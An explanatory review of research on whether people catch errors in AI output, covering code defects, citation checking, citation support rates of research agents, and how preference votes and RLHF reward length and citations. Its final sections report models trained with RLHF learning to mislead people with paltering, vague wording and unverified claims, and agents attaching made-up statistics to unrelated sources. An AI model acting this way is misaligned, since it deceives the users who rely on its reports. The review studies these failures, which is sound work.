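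These samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. If the layout made no difference, a gap as large as that between 8 of 9 and 5 of 10 would arise by chance about 14% of the time, and this flaw gave the most favourable result of many. The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so the layout wasn't the only change. The technical detail in the alternatives may have distracted people from a simple flaw. On four other tasks, however, participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though the alternatives had little to do with those flaws. Perhaps seeing any alternative reminded them that the AI had made a choice.

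Llama-3.1-70B was far weaker than the models of late 2026, which would probably avoid many of these flaws. The findings about readers should stay accurate longer than the findings about the model, because marketing managers don't get more training in statistics when models improve.

### Code with silent defects

People can run code, unlike a written analysis. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people working with a coding agent, an AI that edits program files by itself. All could read simple Python, and most rated themselves intermediate programmers. Each completed six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another, and had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in the third. Participants' code had to pass those checks before they could hand it in, but they were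 told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

Each participant faced two silent defects out of these six:

| What the code should do | Silent defect | People who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
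| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Total members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), including 27.8% of those in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They were seldom aware of what they had missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed between rounds (4.17 in the first and 4.09 in the second), even though the researchers had shown participants how their first three solutions performed before the second round began.

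Dissanayake and colleagues also worked out where each attempt at checking failed. In six of the 43 misses, the participant ran only the compulsory checks. In 23, they added only general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, they tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

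In the billing task, the faulty code gives the right total for the supplied example and for a test with a cancelled charge. A more useful test is to enter a charge and an equal refund. The total should be zero, but the code shows the full charge. Running this test takes little knowledge of Python, but someone has to think of it. In about two-thirds of the misses, the participant had not yet tested any particular requirement.

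Participants went beyond the compulsory checks about as often in the second round (91% of tasks) as in the first (92%). But their checks addressed a specific requirement in 63% of tasks, up from 50%, and they recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%. The increase in checks that addressed a specific requirement could be due to chance, but the increase in recognised defects is unlikely to be. The improvement may have come from practice, from seeing their earlier results or from guessing that the study contained traps. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect a trap.

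People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found and fixed the defect, and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that looking longer helps. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they caught, and one said the opposite.

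### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Several participants told Dissanayake and colleagues that an obvious error had made them more careful, but the effect seems to have been brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The correct task may have restored their trust.

The evidence for this is thin, since the 11 tasks came from just six people and the difference is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.046). The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, so it deserves a larger study. Participants as a whole caught silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

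Visible failures also change people's task from judging whether the code is correct to fixing it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course who had to produce working code using GPT-4o-mini. Whenever the AI's code was correct, the teaching platform tried to insert a realistic bug before showing it to the student. Hidden tests then reported the failure, and the student could edit the code or write a new prompt. Across 2,636 sessions, students edited the code themselves more often after a planted bug than after one of the AI's own failures, and their next attempt succeeded more often.

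These students were beginners, but they knew from the tests that the code was wrong, could see a case in which it failed, and had a week to finish. Pădurean and colleagues measured how well people repair code that they know is broken, which is a different skill from noticing that it is broken. Noticing may be harder. In the coding-agent experiment, participants fixed the silent defect in 26 of the 30 tasks in which they recognised it from their checks, so many people who miss such a defect could perhaps deal with it if something drew their attention to it.

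### How much expertise helps

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The trend is plausible, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The beginners had about a dozen of these tasks in total, so their 16.7% amounts to two successes. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

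A larger experiment found no benefit from experience. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a rule. Some researchers hope that programmers can review a few AI-written assertions instead of reading all of an AI's code. Participants saw a short, correct function and an assertion about it written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and judged whether the assertion was right.

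The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and caught 49.0% of the wrong ones. Random guessing would catch about as many wrong assertions, but it would also reject half of the correct ones, and the programmers rejected only 26%. They could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In one example, a function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion failed on correct output if a shared item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw that assertion noticed the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

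Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that years of experience, skill in Python or practice at writing assertions predicted who judged correctly. This contradicts the other experiment less than it seems to. Everyone in the sample could program, so their expertise varied less than it would between programmers and the public. They also had just one line to judge, while participants in the coding agent experiment had to decide for themselves what might go wrong, and experience may help more with that.

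The researchers also asked ten more programmers to think aloud. The programmers did best when they could match each condition in the assertion with one in the function's written description. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. In one case, the description said that the numbers had to be integers, and a programmer noticed that the assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion". The marketing professionals rarely found omissions like this, but they had to supply their own requirements, whereas the programmer had a list to compare the assertion with.

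General reasoning ability seems to help as well. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, and people who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow them.

None of these experiments gave programmers and non-programmers the same material to check, so they don't show how large the gap between them is. But training offers limited protection, since even the advanced programmers left about four in ten silent defects in place. Hiring a programmer to check an AI's code gives a non-expert a better chance of finding the errors, but doesn't guarantee that they will all be found.

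### Physical and technical designs

No experiment appears to have tested whether non-engineers can find known errors in a machine, circuit or building that an AI designed. In the closest study, published in *Human-AI Interaction*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 undergraduates who were taking or had recently taken a course on digital circuits. The students compared answers from pairs of models, chosen from GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku, to ten questions about circuit diagrams. No model fully solved any of the first seven questions, but in 68% of their judgments on those questions, the students labelled a wrong answer as correct.

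That figure is a rough guide at best. The researchers used another AI system to mark the answers against the official solutions, and counted an answer as wrong if it contained a single wrong step. They also asked students which model had given the correct answer, which could have led students to pick one even though "none of them" was an option. Thota and colleagues tested the analysis of existing circuits, whereas a non-expert who wants something built has to judge a new design. Their participants also had relevant training.

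Studies of design tools have mostly involved trained designers too. In *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create* (2023), designers who used AI tools for manufacturing couldn't tell whether odd features of a part were intentional or glitches. Some gave up and accepted results they didn't like. The 20 participants in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) had mechanical engineering backgrounds and knew the design software well, but had never used its AI feature. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), ten people with at least three years' experience of computer-aided design designed gears for a model wind turbine with an AI's help.

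AI systems can now produce whole designs. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on cases from engineering practice. It concludes that AI can now build parts and assemblies, and develop designs from a description of what they must do, but professionals still need to verify the results. *pcbGPT* (2026) presents a system that turns written requirements into circuit diagrams. Its remaining errors are mostly in component values, connection details and supporting circuitry, and the paper leaves it to people who know hardware to find and correct them.

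A non-expert would probably struggle to find errors like these. Someone who can't read circuit diagrams can't tell one with a wrong value from a correct one. Participants in the coding experiment could at least run the code on an unusual input, but the cabin owner in the earlier example can't test a solar power system that hasn't been built. This is an inference from experiments on code and written analyses, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

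### From the laboratory to real work

The catch rates in these experiments depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Dissanayake and colleagues wrote six defects that they considered comparable, and saw no sign of large differences in pilot tests. Participants then fixed one defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. With a different selection, the overall rate of 39% could have been half as high or nearly twice as high. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, because participants are randomly assigned to versions. For instance, the finding that wrong AI advice makes people less accurate than no advice doesn't depend on the exact difficulty of the puzzles.

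Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they usually are in practice. All the marketing analyses had flaws, as did about half of the puzzle answers and assertions and two-thirds of the coding agent's first attempts. The shop owner may get dozens of good results from an AI before the first bad one. In interviews before the coding experiment, one regular AI user described checking a system's work at first, then stopping once it was clearly doing a good job. Participants who expect errors, or have just read a warning about them, may well catch more than they would on an ordinary day.

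Other differences could make people better at checking in real life than in these experiments. Participants had only cents or a few dollars to lose, and one told Dissanayake and colleagues that the coding tasks "felt low stakes" and so didn't seem worth as much effort. People who have to live with the result may check more carefully. They can also leave the work overnight, ask a colleague or learn of errors from customers' complaints. And they know their own business better than any participant could know a made-up TV company. Virk and Liu accept that marketing professionals might find more errors in their usual surroundings.

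But people with more at stake don't always have more time to check. One interviewee in the coding study said they checked less when rushing, even though quality suffered. The experiments can't show whether stakes or time pressure has the stronger effect, so catch rates in real work could be higher or lower than those in the experiments.

The experiments also involved much smaller pieces of work than people now delegate. Participants judged one answer, one line of code, one function or one short account of an analysis at a time. Someone who receives a complete app has to choose which of its hundreds of functions to check, and these catch rates can apply only to the functions they choose.

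## Experiments on whether readers check citations

In experiments, most readers don't look at the sources, even though citations should make a long report easier to check. Wrong links also raised trust about as much as correct ones in these experiments.

### What checking one citation involves

To check a citation, a reader has to find out whether the source exists, whether it contains the claim, whether the rest of the source changes what the claim means, and whether the source is reliable.

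Li and Aral (2025) report in *Human Trust in AI Search* that they searched Google for "government policy to fight inflation" in January 2024. Google's AI-written answer listed more government spending and lower tax rates, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

Anyone who clicks the link finds that the article exists. It is about policies of this kind, so it presumably contains the claim. But governments spend more and tax less during deflation, when prices are falling, to push prices back up, so the advice is backwards as a way to fight inflation. The article itself may be reliable. The working link answers only the first question, whether the source exists, and the mistake doesn't show up until the third.

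Another of Google's answers failed on the second question. It gave ages 19 to 26 as the group that needs a tetanus booster every ten years, but the page it cited recommends the booster for a much wider range of ages. A 50-year-old who trusted the link could wrongly conclude that they didn't need one.

The first two questions take patience more than training. The third takes some grasp of the subject, since someone who confuses inflation with deflation could read the article's title and notice nothing wrong. The fourth is often the hardest, because a respectable name isn't enough to answer it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) scored 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave in July 2025. Qwen3's references ranked second for the authority of their sources and last for accuracy. The researchers gave invented and unreachable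 references the lowest mark for accuracy, but these could still score well for authority if the supposed publisher was reputable.

### Trust in answers with citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 paid participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers in March 2024, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were either relevant pages, which a Google search found after GPT-4 had written the answer, or random pages from earlier participants' questions.

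Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance. The analysis treats every rating as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the results are less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

In Ding and colleagues' study, after adjusting for participants' backgrounds, trust was 0.39 points higher with relevant citations and only about 0.13 points higher with random ones. The second difference could easily be chance, so the study only weakly supports their conclusion that even random citations raise trust.

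The gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to explain. Participants saw only a number such as [1] unless they moved the mouse over it to reveal the web address, which they did for about one answer in ten. Those answers alone could lower the average by 0.27 points only if their ratings fell by nearly three points. But answers with random citations that people had checked averaged 7.55, only about half a point below cited answers in general. Perhaps the people who got random citations happened to be slightly less trusting from the start.

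Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation as checking it. This is a generous measure, since a web address is barely enough to answer even the first of the four questions. By this measure, participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 83 of 197 people (42%) checked at least once. Among people shown five citations, 59 of 101 checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 among those shown one. Five citations give people more to check, but they also make it more likely that the mouse will pass over one by accident.

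Ouyang and Narechania saw similar behaviour in a much smaller study. They asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but did not mention the references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5.

### Does checking lower trust, or does doubt lead to checking?

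Ding and colleagues found that participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The theory behind their experiment predicts that distrust leads to checking. It draws on the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work suggests that trusting someone means being willing not to monitor them, so people should check the answers they already doubt. However, Ding and colleagues describe the result as a decrease in trust when people checked, which sounds as if checking caused the distrust. A third factor could also cause both. For example, someone who knows a little about the subject may be harder to impress and more curious about the source.

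The experiment can't settle this, because participants chose when to check and rated each answer only once. However, people who checked a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's next few answers any less, which favours doubt as the cause. If an irrelevant address had lowered their trust, some of that effect should have carried over. To find out, researchers could tell a random half of participants to check every citation and compare their ratings with the other half's.

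Whether doubt leads people to check citations matters for chatbot design. If it does, a citation that reduces their doubt may also make them less likely to open it.

### Broken and irrelevant links

Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment in March and April 2024, with 4,927 American adults. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The sample matched the US population fairly well on gender and ethnicity but had too few people over 65. Each person read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. They then used seven-point scales to rate how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and how willing they would be to share it with a friend.

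Every group read the same text, and the researchers changed only what surrounded it:

| Change | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links added to a plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One bad link, compared with all links valid | −0.02* | −0.01* |
| Highlighting added to show how certain statements were | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Only doubtful statements highlighted, compared with doubtful and well-supported ones | −0.34 | −0.49 |
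| "5–35% of users found this helpful", compared with 65–95% | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| General explanation of how AI search works | −0.01* | +0.01* |
| Same text presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04* | +0.14 |

The starred differences could be due to chance. Adding links has a real but small effect, since individual ratings typically vary by more than a point. When Li and Aral reshuffled people among the groups at random, an effect on trust this large appeared about 3% of the time. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology, who are probably the least able to judge an answer by other means.

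To test bad links, the researchers replaced one link in an answer, usually with a broken link and sometimes with a working link to an irrelevant page. This is a milder change than "invented references" suggests. Participants would notice it only by clicking that link, so the result mainly shows that few did, even though the researchers had warned everyone at the start that some information might be fictitious.

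Participants paid some attention to the links. They spent about six seconds longer on each page than people who saw the plain answer, and made about 0.3 more clicks per page. If all the extra clicks were on links, people opened roughly one link for every three answers. Most of the extra time went on the first few answers, but people whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer no less than others trusted their first answer.

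Links clearly affected trust for only three of the nine questions. One was the inflation question, whose answer cited the article about deflation.

Highlighting, by contrast, lowered readers' trust, which may have been appropriate, since Li and Aral marked statements in orange when they had found conflicting evidence online. But people also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer, so they seem to have treated the highlighting as a final judgement rather than a reason to investigate.

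### How often citations hold up

Whether trusting citations is a mistake depends on how often cited sources support the claims. Researchers call this citation support. They usually measure it for deep research agents, AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions and published the results in May. Their software fetched each cited page, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

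| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly every link worked and most led to a page on the right subject, so a reader who clicked and skimmed would usually have been satisfied. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than 4.5. As the limit on searches and other tool use rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

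A model can also cite a passage that was not the source of its claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

*OpenBioRQ* (June 2026) examined 4,649 citations that three open models, mostly DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, made to real biomedical papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly supported it in 47%, and was the wrong paper in 16%.

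*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) tested three leading open-source research systems on 20 tasks. It measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that have a supporting one. Recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. TrajectoryKit often attached a made-up statistic to a source that didn't contain it. But low recall doesn't always mean false citations, because sentences with no citation also lower it. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers can't open.

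There is less evidence on the newest systems. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored reports from nine products in November. For evidence, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Claude Opus 5 scored 70 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. These scores reflect the quality of the sources and how well they support the report, so 86 doesn't mean that 86% of the citations support the claims they are attached to.

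Newer models are better at quoting their sources word for word. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash backed at least 98% of their clinical claims with a quotation that appeared verbatim in the source, while the older GPT-4.1 mini managed at most 63%. A quotation saves the reader from searching a long document, but it can be genuine and still not support the claim. For example, a quotation about government spending from the article on deflation would also count as a verbatim match.

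### How the measurements work and where they go wrong

To measure how well a report's citations support it, researchers first split the report into sentences or smaller claims. A judging prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026) uses the example of a sentence saying that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. The sentence contains two claims, and a source that gives only the launch date supports only one of them. The researchers then match each claim to its citation, get the text of the source, and ask a language model whether the source supports the claim.

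Sentences can be matched to the wrong citation before the judge reads anything, because Onweller and colleagues assume that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it. If the citation was meant only for the last sentence, the others count as unsupported. This could also exaggerate the harm from extra searching if the reports that drew on more searches had longer passages between citations.

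Judges may also see too little of the source. Onweller and colleagues gave the relevance judge only 5,000 characters, or less than two pages. If the support judge had the same limit, it would have rejected any claim whose evidence came later in the source. Hirsch and colleagues used the pages that each system had saved during its research, which avoided the risk that a page had changed or disappeared by the time someone downloaded it again.

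Support rates depend heavily on how doubtful cases are counted. Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. *InsightRAG* (2026) counts partial support as support, but treats a source that nobody can obtain as a failure. In *OpenBioRQ*, the support rate is 37% if partial support doesn't count and 84% if it does.

Splitting a report can also hide errors. A judge that compares "governments can raise spending and cut taxes" with the article on deflation could easily accept it, because the sentence is wrong only as part of an answer about inflation. A judge that looks only for support also won't notice if the source is unreliable.

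AI judges disagree with people and with each other, even on the same material. The judge that Hirsch and colleagues used to classify errors gave the same label as human reviewers for 76% of 50 sentences. In *CompareDR*, the AI judge and a human reviewer agreed on which of two reports had better evidence, or that they were tied, in only 47 of 80 pairs. In *OpenBioRQ*, one judge put the share of wrong papers at 16% and a second put it at 11%. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports higher agreement. People agreed with an automatic checker on 188 of 200 claims it had marked as refuted. But that audit covers only the errors the checker flagged, so it can't show how many it missed.

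Ordinary judging errors probably can't explain the low support rates. Suppose sources supported 90% of GPT-5.4's claims, and the judge wrongly passed one in ten of the rest. To get 47.7%, the judge would also have to reject nearly half of the supported claims. Truncated sources might cause that many mistakes, but Hirsch and colleagues didn't rely on shortened web pages and still found low rates. The exact percentages are uncertain, but readers shouldn't assume that nearly all citations support their claims.

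### What a reader gains or loses by trusting citations

Working links are a poor sign of quality because good reports are hardly more likely to have them than bad ones. A reader who judged the models by their links would rank GPT-5.4 above Claude Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.4's citations supported its claims far less often. People who vote for the answer with more citations could even be choosing the weaker one. Onweller and colleagues found that OpenAI's models gave the most citations, but these supported the claims less often than the citations from Anthropic's models did.

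Links raised trust only slightly, by about 0.4 points out of ten in one experiment and 0.1 out of seven in the other. People already trusted answers without citations at 7.7 out of ten. Failing to open the links therefore harms readers more than the extra trust does.

In the earlier example of a report with 60 citations, about 31 would fail to support their claims at GPT-5.4's rate, and about 14 at Claude Opus 4.5's. A claim can be true even if the AI cited the wrong page for it, and these studies don't show how many unsupported claims are false.

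Spot checks work much better at these rates than when only 5% of citations are wrong. Three checks would find at least one unsupported claim 89% of the time at GPT-5.4's rate and 55% of the time at Claude Opus 4.5's, assuming errors are independent. If each check takes five minutes, a reader could learn in 15 minutes that a report needs more care.

Checking is even more worthwhile for the claims that matter most. Suppose the shop owner plans to rely on one tax rule from such a report, and a mistake would cost $2,000. If half of the claims are unsupported and a quarter of those are false, the rule has about a one in eight chance of being wrong. If opening the source would expose a mistake 80% of the time, the check saves $200 on average and takes about $2.50 worth of the owner's time. Most of the other 59 claims probably make no difference to the shop, so the owner can leave them unchecked.

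## What human ratings reward and how training amplifies it

Readers' preferences also shape the answers they get later, because AI companies use people's choices to rank their models and train new ones. On websites such as Chatbot Arena, anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Researchers call records of these choices "preference data".

### How votes become numbers

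Researchers usually analyse the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, *β*. The chance that model A's answer beats model B's depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*A − *β*B))

Two equally strong models each win half of the votes. A model with a lead of 1 wins about 73%, and one with a lead of 2 wins about 88%.

Some of a model's strength may come from the style of its answers. To measure this, researchers add a term *γz* to the difference in strengths, where *z* is how far A's answer exceeds B's in some feature, such as length, and *γ* is how much that feature helps. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, divides the difference between the two answers' values for a feature by their sum, then rescales the result so that features can be compared. A 20-token gap therefore counts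 for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

LMSYS found that length mattered far more than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 before LMSYS controlled for length, so much of their apparent appeal came from appearing in longer answers. Adjusting for style changed the rankings: GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

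### What the public votes for

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models that search the web. People from 136 countries used the site during seven weeks in spring 2025 and asked whatever they liked.

Voters favoured answers with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.209. If two models are otherwise equal, the one that leads by one unit in citations wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.209), or about 55%, of votes. The unit is a rescaled relative difference in citation counts, not one citation. For example, if one unit were a difference equal to a third of the two answers' combined citations, an answer with ten citations would be one unit ahead of one with five, but an answer with 30 would be only about a quarter of a unit ahead of one with 25.

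Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, which corresponds to about 58% of votes for an answer one unit longer. Longer answers usually have room for more citations, so a preference for length could be mistaken for a preference for citations, or the reverse. But when Arena, which runs the site, analyzed about 7,000 of the early votes, it found that length and citations each mattered after adjusting for the other.

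To test whether voters noticed bad citations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare claims with their cited pages in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.285, almost the same as the 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect. This fits the experiments in which random or broken links did little to lower trust. In both cases, the likely reason is that few people open the links.

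However, answers with more irrelevant citations probably also make more claims, and voters may have liked the claims. These results are all correlations, since nobody randomly assigned extra citations to answers. The votes weren't arbitrary, since three experts who judged 100 of the pairs agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What researchers vote for

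Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar comparison with scientists. They trained 102 researchers, mostly PhD students with at least two publications each, and collected 20,832 votes on answers to questions about scientific literature. These voters cared less about length and much more about whether a citation was right. The percentages show how often a one-unit lead would win between otherwise equal models:

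| What the answer has more of | Public voters (Search Arena) | Researchers (SciArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |
| Citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| Citations that don't support the claim | 0.273 (57%) | −0.154 (46%) |

The last row isn't quite like for like, because the figure for researchers also includes citations that contradict the claim.

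Expertise could well help protect people from being impressed by length and links, since a researcher may know the cited paper. SciArena's answers also named authors and years in the text, so a voter could recognise a misused paper without clicking a link.

But the task may matter as much. When Search Arena's users asked for a simple fact, their length coefficient was only 0.156, close to the researchers' 0.141. The public's preference for long answers came mainly from other requests, such as analysis and creative writing, where a longer answer often offers more.

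The two sites also built their comparisons differently. Zhao and colleagues gave both models the same retrieved papers, asked for plain text and used another model to make the formatting consistent. Search Arena's models did their own searches, so an answer with more citations may have drawn on more information. Isolating the effect of expertise would require showing the same pairs of answers to researchers and to the public, which nobody seems to have done.

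### Varied sources, but fewer citations

In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* and found that researchers preferred fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's citation count relative to its rival's lowered its chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of its sources raised that chance by 1.8 points.

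These are largely the same votes that had given citations a slightly positive coefficient. The sign probably changed because the new analysis separates the number of citations from their variety. It measures variety by entropy, which is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. An answer that cites eight papers once each has an entropy of 3 bits, and citing each paper twice raises the count to 16 but leaves the entropy at 3 bits. With variety held fixed, extra citations are mostly repeats, and the researchers may have disliked seeing the same papers repeatedly. The result doesn't show that they would have preferred four sources to eight.

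Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset of 169 answer pairs judged by people with doctoral-level training. Variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 11.7 points, and a higher citation count lowered it by 6.5. Mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 points, so these judges paid attention to at least some citation errors.

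Length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points in ResearchQA but had no clear effect in SciArena. Both groups of judges were experts, so expertise alone doesn't remove a preference for long answers. But every ResearchQA pair compared the same two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them wrote answers that were both longer and better, the measured effect of length would include the effect of quality.

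### Useful thoroughness and over-built outputs

An over-built output is longer or has more parts, features or references than the task needs. Suppose the shop owner asks two AIs for a promotional-code box. One delivers only the box, while the other adds a loyalty-points page, a countdown timer and a sales dashboard. In a quick comparison, the second app looks more generous, and each extra is easy to see. The extra work comes later, when the owner has to check four features instead of one, plus six possible conflicts between them. Someone who votes and closes the page never has to do that checking, and chat logs suggest that people question finished artifacts less than other replies.

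Apparently no one has added needless features to a working program and measured whether people prefer it. The nearest evidence is about text. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used a model to help write deliberately flawed answers, then had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. This shows that people rate answers lower for being too short, which isn't quite the same as preferring answers with unnecessary material.

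People often have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. When Zhao and colleagues asked four researchers to try several tools, they found that long reports from deep research agents sometimes contained more useful information on open-ended questions. In an analysis of poor answers, lack of detail was one of the five most common faults. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which may be both longer and more likely to be right.

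The 2026 reanalysis of SciArena helps separate thoroughness from padding because it measured how much of each answer's content was missing from the other answer. More unique content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points, while length itself made no clear difference, so researchers seem to have wanted more content rather than more words. But the measure doesn't distinguish useful content from useless content, so it would count the loyalty-points page as unique content.

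A better test is whether the user would miss a part enough to justify the effort of checking it. The owner didn't ask for a message saying that a code has expired, but customers will need one, and the owner can check it in a minute. The sales dashboard fails the test if the owner already gets the same figures from the bank. Raters who vote on whole answers can't record this difference, because one vote covers both the message and the dashboard.

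### How training amplifies a preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns these votes into changes in a model. It usually works like this:

1. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions, often because they have trained it to imitate good examples.
2. People compare pairs of its answers and choose the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score. They adjust it until the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.
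4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step repeats many thousands of times without a person reading the answers.

The last step of training can greatly amplify a slight preference. People on Search Arena chose an answer one unit longer about 58% of the time, but a program that always picks the higher score would choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers every time. Suppose a reward model adds 0.334 to the score for each unit of length and 0.5 for being right. A wrong answer that is two units longer then outscores a right one. If the model being trained can't work out the right answer, it can still raise its score by writing more. Developers usually limit this effect by penalising the model for drifting too far from its starting point, but the incentive remains.

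*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write longer, lower-quality answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test about marketplace products, RLHF also led to more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

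Developers often replace human voters with AI judges to save money, but AI judges have their own biases. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) found that an automatic judge favoured long answers. Adjusting for length raised the correlation between its rankings and those of Chatbot Arena's human voters from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge favoured length even more than people did.

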